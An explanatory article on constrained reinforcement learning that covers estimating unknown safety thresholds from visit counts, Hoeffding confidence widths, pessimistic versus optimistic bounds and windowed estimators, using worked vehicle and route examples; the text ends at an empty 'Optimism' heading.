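# Estimating safety thresholds from visit counts in constrained reinforcement learning: pessimistic and optimistic bounds

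## Constrained decision problems, safety thresholds and visit counts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. Each action brings a numerical reward and a new situation, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, such as a measure of how safely a vehicle drives, that the agent must keep above some limit. Researchers usually set this limit in advance, but sometimes nobody knows what it should be. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle on roads it has never travelled, perhaps in a country with different traffic laws. A clinical trial of a new drug poses the same problem when nobody has yet established the safe dose. The agent then has to estimate the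 limit from samples, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many it has. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from theorems about small, idealised problems and simulations of similar size.

### The constrained Markov decision process

At each step, the vehicle (the agent) is in some state, described by its position, its speed and the visibility, and picks an action, such as braking or turning. A state together with an action available there is a state-action pair. One trip is an episode and lasts a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. The agent makes T trips from the same starting point. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for the current state-action pair, and they don't depend on anything earlier. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state at each step.

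Every step yields a reward between 0 and 1, say for progress towards the destination, and R(π) is the expected total reward over an episode under policy π. Every step also yields a safety score between 0 and 1, with expected total G(π). A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, then poses this problem:

maximise R(π) subject to G(π) ≥ α.

The safety threshold α is a number between 0 and H. A CMDP can have several such constraints, each with its own score and threshold.

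Suppose H is 10 and the first action commits the vehicle to one driving style for the whole trip. Driving fast earns an expected reward of 8 and a safety score of 6, while driving slowly earns 5 and 9. If the threshold is 7, fast driving fails. Slow driving passes with 2 to spare but earns 3 less reward. The best policy chooses fast driving with probability two thirds, which gives a safety score of exactly 7 and an expected reward of 7. Randomising like this is normal in CMDPs. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that there may be no deterministic policy that does as well.

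Efroni and colleagues, like much of the field, measure harm instead of safety. Each step has a cost, and the expected total cost must not exceed a budget. If the cost of a step is one minus its safety score, the expected total cost over H steps is H − G(π), so G(π) ≥ α is equivalent to an expected total cost of at most H − α. For H = 10, a threshold of 7 corresponds to a cost budget of 3, and a stricter threshold of 8 corresponds to a budget of 2. Unless stated otherwise, "threshold" means α, the minimum expected total safety score.

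### What may be unknown

An agent may not know the transitions, the safety score or the threshold, and each gap limits it differently. A vehicle that doesn't know the transitions may know exactly how dangerous ice is but not how often a given turn leads onto it. If it doesn't know the safety score, it can predict where it will end up but not how dangerous that place is. If it knows both but not the threshold, it can calculate that a policy's expected safety score is 7.2 but not whether 7.2 is enough.

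In the setting of Efroni and colleagues, the transitions, rewards and costs are unknown, but the safety threshold is given. They contrast this with concurrent work by Zheng and Ratliff, which assumes known transitions. In Zuo and He's setting, the threshold is also unknown, but after each action the agent receives noisy samples of the reward, the safety score and the threshold, which it can average. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the agent must infer both the cost function and the threshold. The aim is to learn a constraint functionally equivalent to the true one. It is hard to ask for more, because doubling every cost and the threshold leaves the set of safe policies unchanged.

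### Limits on a total and limits on every step

A limit on the expected total cost allows high costs at individual steps, as long as the expected total stays within budget. With a budget of 3 over ten steps, a trip that costs 0.3 at every step uses exactly the whole budget, and so does a trip with three near-collisions at cost 1 each and seven steps at zero cost. A limit of 0.3 on each step would allow only the first trip.

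Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) study limits of this step-wise kind, with a known threshold, in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*. In their measure of violation, a step whose cost is below the threshold does not offset one whose cost is above it. They define an action as safe if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it may lead to also has a safe action.

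Step-wise limits suit cases where a single breach can cause harm. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) give minimum distances between vehicles and maximum doses in treatment as examples. They also report that such limits are much harder to handle than limits on a total, and that many systems enforce them with a separate mechanism that overrides unsafe actions. A limit on the total can also cap the probability of a single breach. If a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and a crash can happen at most once per trip, then the expected total cost is the probability of a crash. A threshold of 9.99 out of 10 then means a crash risk of at most 1%.

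There are intermediate cases. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven common formulations. One of them limits the expected cost at each step, so a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another, though low-cost trips can still offset high-cost ones. Some let the threshold change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a route.

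### Visit counts, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

The agent learns about a state-action pair by taking that action in that state, and the visit count N is the number of times it has done so. Many papers use a separate count for each step of the episode, because braking at step 2 may have different consequences from braking at step 9. The natural estimate of the pair's safety score is the average of the samples collected on visits to the pair.

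Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, bounds how far such an average can stray. For n independent samples between 0 and 1 with true mean μ,

P(|average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

In words, the chance that the average misses the truth by ε or more falls exponentially as samples accumulate. Set the right-hand side equal to a tolerable failure probability δ, solve for ε, and the result is the confidence width:

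ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With δ at 5%, the width is about 0.136 after 100 visits and about 0.068 after 400, so halving the width takes four times as many visits. If the samples range from 0 to H instead of from 0 to 1, the width is H times larger. The formula assumes independent samples, so it gives the same width for a hundred samples from one week of fog as for a hundred from separate days, although the vehicle can learn far less from the foggy week.

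One reliable average is not enough, since the agent plans with all of them at once. The union bound handles this. The probability that at least one of M bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_M) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_M).

Suppose the vehicle's world has 20 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, which gives 600 averages. If each could fail with probability 5%, as many as 30 failures would be unsurprising. To keep the chance of any failure to 5%, we allow each average a failure probability of 0.05/600. The width at 100 visits then grows from 0.136 to about 0.225. This increase is modest for 600 simultaneous guarantees because the width depends on M only through a logarithm.

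There is one more wrinkle. Hoeffding's inequality needs n fixed in advance, but a visit count depends on where earlier samples led the agent. The usual repair is a further union bound over every value the count could take. For counts up to 1,000 this brings the width at 100 visits to about 0.29. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) follows this route for constraint values between 0 and 1, with S states, A actions, m constraints and T episodes, and arrives at a width of

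min{ 1, √( 4 ln(TSAm/δ) / max{1, N} ) }.

The "max" avoids dividing by zero at a pair the agent has never tried. The "min" caps the width at 1, the whole range of the score, which is the right width when there is no information.

How fast the counts grow depends on the policy. If a policy reaches a given pair at a given step with probability q, the expected count after T episodes is qT, so collecting 100 samples at a junction that comes up on one trip in a hundred takes about 10,000 trips. Together, these probabilities form the policy's occupancy measure. Multiplying each q by its safety score and summing gives G(π), and the same sum with rewards gives R(π). Both are linear in q, so a linear program can solve a small CMDP when all its quantities are known.

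### Optimism and pessimism

The agent now has an interval for each unknown quantity and has to act on some number inside it. Optimism means taking the end that would be good news for the agent, and pessimism means taking the end that would be bad news. Which end that is depends on the quantity:

| Quantity | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | estimate + width | estimate − width |
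| Safety score | estimate + width | estimate − width |
| Safety threshold | estimate − width | estimate + width |
| Cost | estimate − width | estimate + width |
| Cost budget | estimate + width | estimate − width |

If the vehicle's threshold estimate is 7 with a width of 0.5, the pessimistic threshold is 7.5 (a cost budget of 2.5) and the optimistic threshold is 6.5 (a budget of 3.5). Zuo and He's notation table swaps the two labels, but in their definitions and theorems the higher threshold is the pessimistic one.

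Optimism is the standard approach to exploration. A rarely tried action has a wide confidence interval, so its optimistic reward estimate is high and the agent tries it. If the action isn't good, the visit narrows the interval and gives the agent less reason to try it again. Efroni and colleagues extend this idea to constraints by requiring that the best safe policy remain permitted in every episode. Some unsafe policies also remain permitted until the agent has gathered enough evidence to rule them out.

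Any policy that meets a pessimistic threshold also meets the true one, provided the interval contains the true threshold and the agent evaluates the policy correctly. But a pessimistic threshold may exclude the best policy, or every policy. In the vehicle example, no policy scores above 9, so an estimate of 7 with a width of 2.5 gives a threshold of 9.5, which no policy can meet. Pessimism can also persist, because an agent that avoids a road gathers no samples there to narrow the interval. An algorithm can be optimistic about rewards while being pessimistic about safety.

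### Regret and the two kinds of violation

To judge a learner, researchers add up its errors over all T episodes. Let π_t be the policy in episode t and R⋆ the reward of the best policy that meets the constraints. Then:

- reward regret is the sum of R⋆ − R(π_t);
- weak violation is the sum of α − G(π_t);
- strong violation is the sum of max{0, α − G(π_t)}.

When there are several constraints, the usual measure is the violation of the worst one. All of these measures use expected totals, so an unlucky trip under a safe policy adds nothing to the violation.

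Four episodes of the vehicle example illustrate the difference between weak and strong violation. In episodes 1 and 3, the agent drives fast. In episodes 2 and 4, it follows a careful policy that picks the fast style one time in three, which gives a safety score of 8 and a reward of 6. The safety threshold and the highest reward of any safe policy are both 7.

| Episode | Safety score | Shortfall in safety | Reward | Reward lost |
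|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fast) | 6 | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| 2 (careful) | 8 | −1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 (fast) | 6 | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| 4 (careful) | 8 | −1 | 6 | 1 |

The weak violation is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the reward regret is also zero. The strong violation is 2, because two of the four trips each violated the constraint by 1.

Efroni and colleagues drew this distinction for CMDPs in 2020 and named the effect "error cancellations". Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that driving very safely in the next episode does not make up for having crashed into a wall in this one. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. Weak violation is a reasonable measure when the harm averages out,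 as with a fuel budget spread over a year, but it is close to useless for collisions.

Theorems usually state how these sums grow with T. A bound of order √T, written Õ(√T) when it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, means that the average error per episode shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the strong violation over 10,000 episodes is 100, at most 1,000 episodes fell short by 0.1 or more. The same limit doesn't follow from a weak violation of 100, because episodes above the threshold can offset those below it.

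### The Slater condition and the price of a violation

Most of the theory assumes the Slater condition, which states that at least one policy π₀ satisfies G(π₀) ≥ α + ξ for some slack ξ > 0. Slow driving scores 9 against a threshold of 7, so it satisfies the condition with a slack of 2. The agent need not have found such a policy. Some algorithms, however, require that the agent be given a safe baseline policy before learning starts, which is much harder to provide on an unfamiliar road.

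The amount of slack affects how long learning takes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that, when the final policy may violate the constraints by a small ε, on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best reward. When the final policy must not violate them at all, the bound becomes SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ measures the slack, so halving the slack quadruples the bound.

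Slack also limits how expensive safety can get, in a precise sense. A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of safety shortfall. Instead of imposing the constraint outright, the agent maximises the Lagrangian,

R(π) + λ(G(π) − α),

which charges for a shortfall and pays for a surplus. In the vehicle example fast driving is worth 8 − λ and slow driving 5 + 2λ. When the price is below 1 the agent drives fast, and when it is above 1 the agent drives slowly. At exactly 1 both styles are worth 7, which is also the reward of the best safe policy. Mathematicians call this agreement strong duality, and the Slater condition guarantees it.

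At the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ, no policy has a Lagrangian value above R⋆. Applying this to π₀ gives R(π₀) + λξ ≤ R⋆, so λ is at most (R⋆ − R(π₀))/ξ. For the vehicle, this bound is (7 − 5)/2 = 1, which happens to equal the optimal multiplier. Müller and colleagues use the looser bound H/ξ, which is 5 here. They call the slack ξ the "Slater gap", while Zuo and He use that term for the ratio.

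A learner does not know the right multiplier at first, so it raises the multiplier after a shortfall and lowers it after a surplus, never below zero. Efroni and colleagues describe this as a game between the agent and the multiplier. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and moves by 0.3 for each unit of shortfall or surplus, and the agent always plays the best policy for the current multiplier. It drives fast until the multiplier reaches 1.2, then slowly once, which lowers the multiplier to 0.6. From then on it repeats a cycle of two fast trips and one slow trip. This is exactly the best mixture, so the average policy is optimal and the weak violation stays small. But two trips in three are unsafe, so the strong violation grows in proportion to T.

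For this reason, Efroni and colleagues could bound only weak violation for their methods based on Lagrange multipliers, though they bounded strong violation for methods that solve a linear program in each episode. Müller and colleagues later proved that a multiplier-based method can also achieve sublinear strong violation. They damp the swings by adding terms to the Lagrangian that favour randomised policies and pull the multiplier towards zero.

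## From repeated visits to a threshold estimate

The agent in Zuo and He's setting estimates an unknown threshold by averaging samples of it, much as it would estimate a reward. The details of this method determine how many visits the agent needs before the estimate is useful, and what happens if the threshold changes in the meantime.

### The growing window

Each threshold sample is a number between 0 and H, noisy but correct on average. The agent keeps a separate record for each constraint, state, action and step of the episode, and after episode t it averages only the samples from the last W episodes:

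estimate = (sum of the threshold samples in the window) / max{1, N}.

Here N is the number of visits within the window, and W is γt rounded down, where γ is a constant with 0 < γ ≤ 1. With γ = 0.5, the agent uses the more recent half of its history. With γ = 1, it uses all of its history, and Zuo and He call this case the Monte Carlo estimator.

Suppose γ = 0.5 and a vehicle has just finished trip 8, so the window covers trips 5 to 8. The vehicle braked at one junction on trips 2, 3, 5 and 8 and received threshold samples of 4, 5, 7 and 8. The windowed estimate is 7.5, the average of the last two samples, while the full history of four samples gives 6. If the threshold has been constant, 6 is the better-founded estimate, but if it rose after trip 4, 7.5 is closer to the truth.

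Zuo and He chose a growing window as a compromise. A fixed-length window keeps discarding useful data, so its estimate never settles, while an estimate from the full history responds slowly to change. A window that grows with t collects more samples over time but still drops the oldest.

### Deriving the width

For a single average of N samples between 0 and H, Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of

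H √( ln(2/δ′) / (2N) ),

where δ′ is the probability that this one average misses by more than the width. The agent has many averages, one for each of m constraints, S states, A actions and H steps, and each of them changes over T episodes. That makes mSAHT averages in all. To keep the chance of any failure below δ, the union bound allows each a failure probability of δ′ = δ/(mSAHT), and the width becomes

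H √( ln(2mSAHT/δ) / (2N) ).

The width that Zuo and He publish has the same shape but a larger constant:

min{ H, √( 4H² ln(mSAHT/δ) / max{1, N} ) }.

The published width has a factor of 4 in front of the logarithm under the square root, where applying Hoeffding's inequality directly gives ½. The published width is therefore almost √8 (about 2.8) times as large. The pessimistic and optimistic thresholds for episode t use the estimate and the width from the end of episode t − 1.

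### Why the visit count needs care

The derivation above treats N as fixed, although N depends on the agent's earlier samples. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on learning from repeated choices, gives an example of this dependence. An algorithm tries an option twice, tries it a third time only if both rewards were 0, and then never tries it again.

Suppose each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the true mean is ½. If the count is three, the first two rewards were both 0, so the average can't exceed ⅓. If the count is two, at least one reward was 1, and the expected average is ⅔. Hoeffding's inequality requires the samples to behave like independent fair coin flips, and they don't in either case.

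Such choices can also bias the average itself. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that if an algorithm returns more often to options that have looked good, the average for each option tends to be too low, because unlucky early samples go uncorrected. Choosing the option with the highest average at the end has the opposite effect, since high averages are partly luck. Both biases reverse for thresholds, because lower values are more attractive. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated threshold will tend to pick one whose estimate is too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

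The textbook's solution is to imagine that the samples for each option are already written in order on a tape, and each visit reveals the next entry. The agent can affect how many entries are revealed but not their values. For any fixed n, the first n entries are independent samples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. A union bound over every possible n then ensures that the bound holds for whatever visit count the agent ends up with.

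A window complicates this slightly because the stretch of tape the agent averages may start anywhere. Each record gains at most one sample per episode, so the bound must cover at most T(T + 1)/2 stretches. Work on changing environments takes the same approach. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) uses a union bound over at most T² combinations of start and end times. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) makes its bound hold for all windows at once, after finding that an earlier analysis had wrongly treated a data-dependent window length as fixed.

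Zuo and He's proof for the full history mentions an additional union bound over the possible counts. Their proof for the growing window leaves this step out. The theorem survives, because the published constant is so generous. Covering every stretch of every tape requires a width of

H √( ln(mSAHT(T + 1)/δ) / (2N) ),

and the extra factor of T + 1 sits inside a logarithm, where it can at most roughly double the logarithm. The published width has a factor of eight to spare. So the loose constant pays for the missing step several times over, provided that the samples are independent and their mean is fixed.

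Intervals can also be built to allow for counts that depend on the data. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct intervals that are valid at every sample size simultaneously, however long data collection lasts. These could replace the union bound over counts for the full-history estimator, but a window with a moving start would still need separate treatment.

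### How many visits a useful width takes

For a problem with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, one constraint, 10,000 episodes and a total failure probability δ of 5%, mSAHT is 10 million, mSAHT/δ is 200 million, and the logarithm of mSAHT/δ is about 19.1. The published width is then √(7,646/N), capped at 10. With Hoeffding's own constant, it is √(990/N).

The table compares the two. The right half shows the effect of γ = 0.5 for a state-action pair that the agent visits at a steady rate, so half of the visits fall within the window.

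| Visits so far | Published width, γ = 1 | Hoeffding's constant, γ = 1 | Visits in window, γ = 0.5 | Published width, γ = 0.5 | Hoeffding's constant, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 50 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 500 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 5,000 | 1.2 | 0.45 |

The threshold is already known to lie between 0 and 10, so a width of 10 is uninformative. The published width stays at 10 until the window contains 77 visits, which takes about 154 visits in total when γ = 0.5. Covering every stretch of the tape properly, as described above, gives widths of 3.8, 1.2 and 0.38 at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 visits. These are only slightly larger than the widths with Hoeffding's constant, so most of the published width is slack in the proof.

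In each episode, the agent visits exactly one of the 100 state-action pairs at each step, so over 10,000 episodes the average pair at a given step receives 100 visits. At the end of the run, the published width for such a pair is 8.7 on a scale of 10, and with γ = 0.5 it is still 10. If the agent spread its visits evenly, it would need nearly 950,000 episodes to bring every width down to 1, or about 111,000 with Hoeffding's constant. In practice, the agent concentrates its visits on the pairs it prefers, which have much narrower intervals than the rest.

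In the vehicle example, the threshold is 7 and the safest policy scores 9. If each threshold sample is a reading of the threshold for the whole trip and the estimate is exactly right, no policy can meet the pessimistic threshold until the width falls to 2, which takes 1,912 visits with the published constant and 248 with Hoeffding's.

The uncertainty is greater if each step has its own threshold. In their proofs, Zuo and He add up the errors at an episode's H steps to get the error in its threshold. Ten steps with a width of 0.87 each give a total uncertainty of 8.7, even after 10,000 visits to each step. But if the ten thresholds add up to at most 10, they average at most 1, so allowing each sample to range up to 10 is overly cautious. If every sample were known to lie between 0 and 1, as safety scores do, all the widths would be a tenth as large.

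Another way to narrow the interval is to use the spread of the samples. Hoeffding's inequality takes account only of their possible range, so the interval remains wide even when the samples hardly vary, a drawback that *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) points out. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved in 2009, uses the sample standard deviation s instead. For samples between 0 and H, the two-sided width is

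s √( 2 ln(4/δ′) / N ) + 7H ln(4/δ′) / (3(N − 1)).

The second term accounts for the error in estimating the variance, and it shrinks faster than the first. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, describes this term as relatively small, but it dominates when there are few samples. Suppose the threshold samples have a standard deviation of 0.5. With the same union bound as before, the Bernstein width is about 5.2 at 100 visits, which is worse than the 3.1 from Hoeffding's inequality. At 1,000 visits it is 0.58 instead of 1.0, and at 10,000 visits it is 0.08 instead of 0.31. A Bernstein width would therefore help most on frequently visited roads and do little for rarely visited ones.

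### When the threshold changes

Zuo and He present the window as a way to handle changing environments. They allow the distributions of rewards, safety scores and thresholds, including their means, to vary from episode to episode. However, their theorem about the estimator compares the estimate with a single mean that does not depend on the episode, so it gives no guarantee for a threshold whose mean changes. The window does not help if rewards, safety scores or transitions change, because Zuo and He estimate these from the full history.

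After episode t, the window begins just after episode (1 − γ)t. If the threshold jumps after episode t₀, the last of the old samples leave the window when (1 − γ)t reaches t₀, at episode t₀/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, the old samples are gone by episode 200 if the jump comes after episode 100, but they remain until episode 10,000 if it comes after episode 5,000. With γ = 0.9, if the threshold jumps after episode 1,000 of a 10,000-episode run, old samples affect the estimate until the end. A smaller γ removes old samples sooner but widens the intervals. With γ = 0.1, the old samples are gone by episode 1.11t₀, but the agent has a tenth of the data and its intervals are about 3.2 times as wide as with the full history.

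Suppose the vehicle brakes at the same junction on every trip, and the true threshold there rises from 5 to 7 after trip 5,000. The next table leaves out sampling noise, uses the published width, and keeps the other numbers the same as before.

| After trip | Old samples in window, γ = 0.5 | Estimate, γ = 0.5 | Pessimistic threshold, γ = 0.5 | Estimate, γ = 1 | Pessimistic threshold, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
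| 5,000 | 100% | 5.00 | 6.75 | 5.00 | 6.24 |
| 6,000 | 67% | 5.67 | 7.26 | 5.33 | 6.46 |
| 8,000 | 25% | 6.50 | 7.88 | 5.75 | 6.73 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 7.00 | 8.24 | 6.00 | 6.87 |

A pessimistic threshold below 7 is no longer pessimistic, because a policy can meet it and still be unsafe. With the full history, the threshold stays below 7 for the entire second half of the run. With γ = 0.5, it stays below 7 until about trip 5,440. The window clearly helps, but part of the improvement comes from the loose constant. With Hoeffding's constant, the pessimistic threshold would stay too low until about trip 8,010, some 3,000 trips after the change.

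Estimates from a growing window are less reliable when the threshold changes gradually. Suppose the threshold rises by 0.0005 per trip, from 3 to 8 over 10,000 trips. The average over the window trails the current value by half the window's length, so with γ = 0.5 the lag after 10,000 trips is 2,500 × 0.0005 = 1.25. The published width at that point is 1.24, slightly less than the lag. If the threshold keeps rising at this rate, the lag grows while the width shrinks, and the interval moves further from the true value. The interval for a pair with few visits still contains the true value, but only because it is too wide to exclude anything.

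A shorter window of fixed length doesn't solve the problem either. Even a small window can leave enough bias to invalidate a confidence interval, according to *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023), which covers estimating a policy's reward from old data. Tuning also has limits. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) study an agent that repeatedly chooses among a few options whose rewards change at most once. Old observations delay changes in the agent's estimates, an effect they call "belief inertia". Methods that keep their full history can lose reward in proportion to the number of rounds T.

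Their main theorem concerns a standard rule that adds a confidence width to an average over a sliding window of fixed length. In the worst case, this rule loses on the order of T^(2/3) whatever the window's length, while other methods lose only about √T on the same problems. With a long window, the agent reacts late to the change, and with a short one, it has to relearn what it has forgotten. The theorem covers rewards and fixed windows, so it does not show how Zuo and He's estimator would perform, but the same two drawbacks apply to estimating thresholds.

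To stay valid when the threshold changes, an interval must include an allowance for that change. *Positioning a Movable Antenna Without CSI* (2026), which addresses the unrelated problem of where to place a radio antenna, proves a bound of this kind. Its width is the usual noise term plus a "staleness" term that grows with the change accumulated over the window. For a plain average of threshold samples, adding the largest difference between the current threshold and any earlier threshold in the window is enough. This difference is 2 in the jump example, so the pessimistic threshold after trip 5,000 would rise from 6.75 to 8.75. The agent would need to know in advance that jumps of this size can happen.

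Research on CMDPs that change over time often assumes this kind of knowledge. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) divides the run into epochs and restarts estimation in each. In one of its two scenarios, the agent knows how much the constraints and transitions can vary within each epoch. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) also uses restarts, and its basic algorithm requires knowing the total amount of variation.

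This knowledge may not be necessary. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) considers a mean that moves by at most Δ per period. The best window then has a length on the order of Δ^(−2/3), which does not grow with time, and gives an error on the order of Δ^(1/3). An algorithm that compares each window with the shorter ones inside it achieves an error of the same order without knowing Δ. For thresholds, this algorithm would let the window shorten after a jump and lengthen while the threshold is stable, which a window of length γt can't do. It would not guarantee safety by itself, since the agent can detect a change only after collecting samples that show it.

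### Pairs without visits

If the agent has never visited a pair, the estimate is 0 and the width is H. For H = 10, the pessimistic threshold is 10, so only a policy with a perfect safety score at every step would pass. The optimistic threshold is −10, which every policy meets. The estimate of 0 is a placeholder that does no harm when combined with the width, but using it alone would mean treating an unvisited pair as if it had no safety requirement.

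When a pair has had few visits, the pessimistic threshold can exceed the highest possible safety score. Suppose the average is 6 after 50 visits. The published width is still 10, so the pessimistic threshold is 16, which is also stricter than the threshold for a pair with no visits. Limiting the interval to between 0 and H would prevent this without weakening the guarantee, because the true threshold lies in that range.

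A visit count can fall if it covers only a window of recent trips, but not if it covers the full history. If the vehicle last used a road on trip 3,000 and γ = 0.5, the last sample leaves the window at trip 6,000, and the estimate returns to 0 with a width of 10. A pessimistic agent that avoids a road will therefore eventually lose its evidence that the road was acceptable. This is reasonable if conditions may have changed, but wasteful if they haven't. The error shrinks only for pairs that the agent keeps visiting, although Zuo and He describe their estimator as asymptotically consistent.

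Some of the scarcity comes from keeping a separate record for every pair. An estimator that pooled samples across pairs would need fewer visits to each, but it would have to assume that the pairs have equal or similar thresholds.

### What it means to sample a threshold

The most demanding assumption is that the agent receives threshold samples at all. An ordinary vehicle sensor can measure safety by the distance to the car ahead, but it can't measure how much distance is enough. That number has to come from another source, such as a roadside system that recommends a safety margin for the current weather, or a human supervisor who gives a slightly different answer each time. The clinical trial that Zuo and He mention has the same difficulty. Patients' reactions show how toxic a dose is, but the level of toxicity that doctors should accept is a judgement that can't be sampled from patients'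 test results.

The samples must also be correct on average. If the supervisor's answers are consistently 0.5 too low, the estimate converges to a value 0.5 below the true threshold, and the interval narrows around that value. At 10,000 visits, the published width of 0.87 would still cover the error, but the width of 0.31 with Hoeffding's constant would not. More visits would not reveal the error, since the agent has nothing to compare the samples with. The agent also receives a sample only when it takes the action, so it must take a potentially dangerous action to learn how strict the requirement for it is.

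Most work on safe exploration assumes that the safety threshold is known and the safety function is uncertain. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent receives noisy measurements of a safety function and has to stay in states where its value is at least a given threshold h. The agent also starts with a set of states already known to be safe, because otherwise nothing would constrain its first action. An ordinary sensor is enough for this setup, but someone has to choose h beforehand.

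When nobody can state or measure the threshold, the agent may have to infer it from human judgements about behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* learns the constraint from preferences and sets the threshold to 0 without loss of generality, since the learned cost function can absorb any other value. The agent then doesn't need to observe a threshold, but it has no threshold samples to average, so a confidence width based on Hoeffding's inequality and visit counts no longer applies.

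## A two-route example under pessimistic and optimistic rules

A hypothetical example shows how the choice between pessimism and optimism affects what the agent learns. A vehicle makes 1,000 trips, each a single-step episode in which it takes one of two routes. The known route earns a reward of 0.4, and its safety score exceeds its threshold by 0.3. The new route earns 0.7 and has a known safety score of 0.6, but the agent doesn't know the route's threshold. Each trip on the new route gives the agent one threshold sample between 0 and 1.

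In world A the new route's threshold is 0.4, so the route is safe with 0.2 to spare. In world B the threshold is 0.8, so the route falls short by 0.2. The agent doesn't know which world it is in. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the average of its samples always equals the true threshold. The agent can't know this either, so it still needs a confidence width. With a total failure probability of 5%, spread over two routes and 1,000 possible visit counts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of

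√( ln(80,000) / (2N) ) ≈ 2.38/√N.

At 142 visits, the width falls below 0.2 and the agent can first tell that the new route is safe in A or unsafe in B. The agent caps its pessimistic threshold at 1 because no threshold can exceed 1.

### Strict pessimism

Under strict pessimism, the agent takes a route only if the route's safety score meets its pessimistic threshold. Before the first visit, the new route's pessimistic threshold is 1. Its safety score is 0.6, so the agent takes the known route. It gets no threshold sample from that trip, so it makes the same choice on the next one. After 1,000 trips, the new route's visit count is still zero. In world A, the agent has lost 0.3 per trip, or 300 in total. In world B, it has avoided any safety violations, but it has no more evidence against the new route than it had in world A.

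Giving the agent 100 threshold samples in world A would not help. The pessimistic threshold would be 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64, still above 0.6, so the agent would never collect the other 42 samples it needs.

Pessimism of this kind is self-confirming, because it prevents the visits that could correct it. Psychologists and economists call a related bias, which arises when unlucky early samples go uncorrected, the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows how large this bias can be even if the learner never avoids an option completely. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more otherwise. The average of all its draws is −0.14 in expectation, and about 59% of such learners end up with a negative average. The bias disappears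 as samples accumulate, which strict pessimism prevents.

With a threshold, overestimates are the errors that persist. Suppose the agent starts with 200 free samples in world A. This gives a width of 0.17, so the agent accepts the new route if the average is at most 0.43. If the average happens to be 0.45, the agent never takes the route and so gets no new samples to correct the error. An average of 0.35 is equally wrong, but the agent takes the route, and the new samples pull the average back towards the true value of 0.4.

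One remedy is to reconsider rejected options at random. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) models an automated improvement loop that drops a new direction after one disappointing trial and reconsiders it with a fixed probability. If that probability is zero and the loop's estimate of its current version is too high, it permanently drops a very slightly better direction more than half the time. Random reconsideration makes this less likely. However, each time an agent reconsiders a road that may be unsafe, it takes the risk that strict pessimism was meant to avoid.

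*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for multi-armed bandits, which are one-step problems with a fixed list of options. There the agent knows the threshold and has to learn the costs, but the arithmetic is the same because only the difference between cost and threshold matters. Trying a safe option reveals nothing about the cost of an unrelated one, so if every option the agent tries must be safe with high probability, it can't learn about the others.

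The problem is solvable if the options are related. Pacchiano and colleagues prove guarantees for costs that are linear in an action's features, provided that the agent can also choose any action between the safe one and each alternative. Drug dosing often meets this last condition because a doctor can raise a dose gradually, but a choice between two routes has no intermediate actions.

### Optimism

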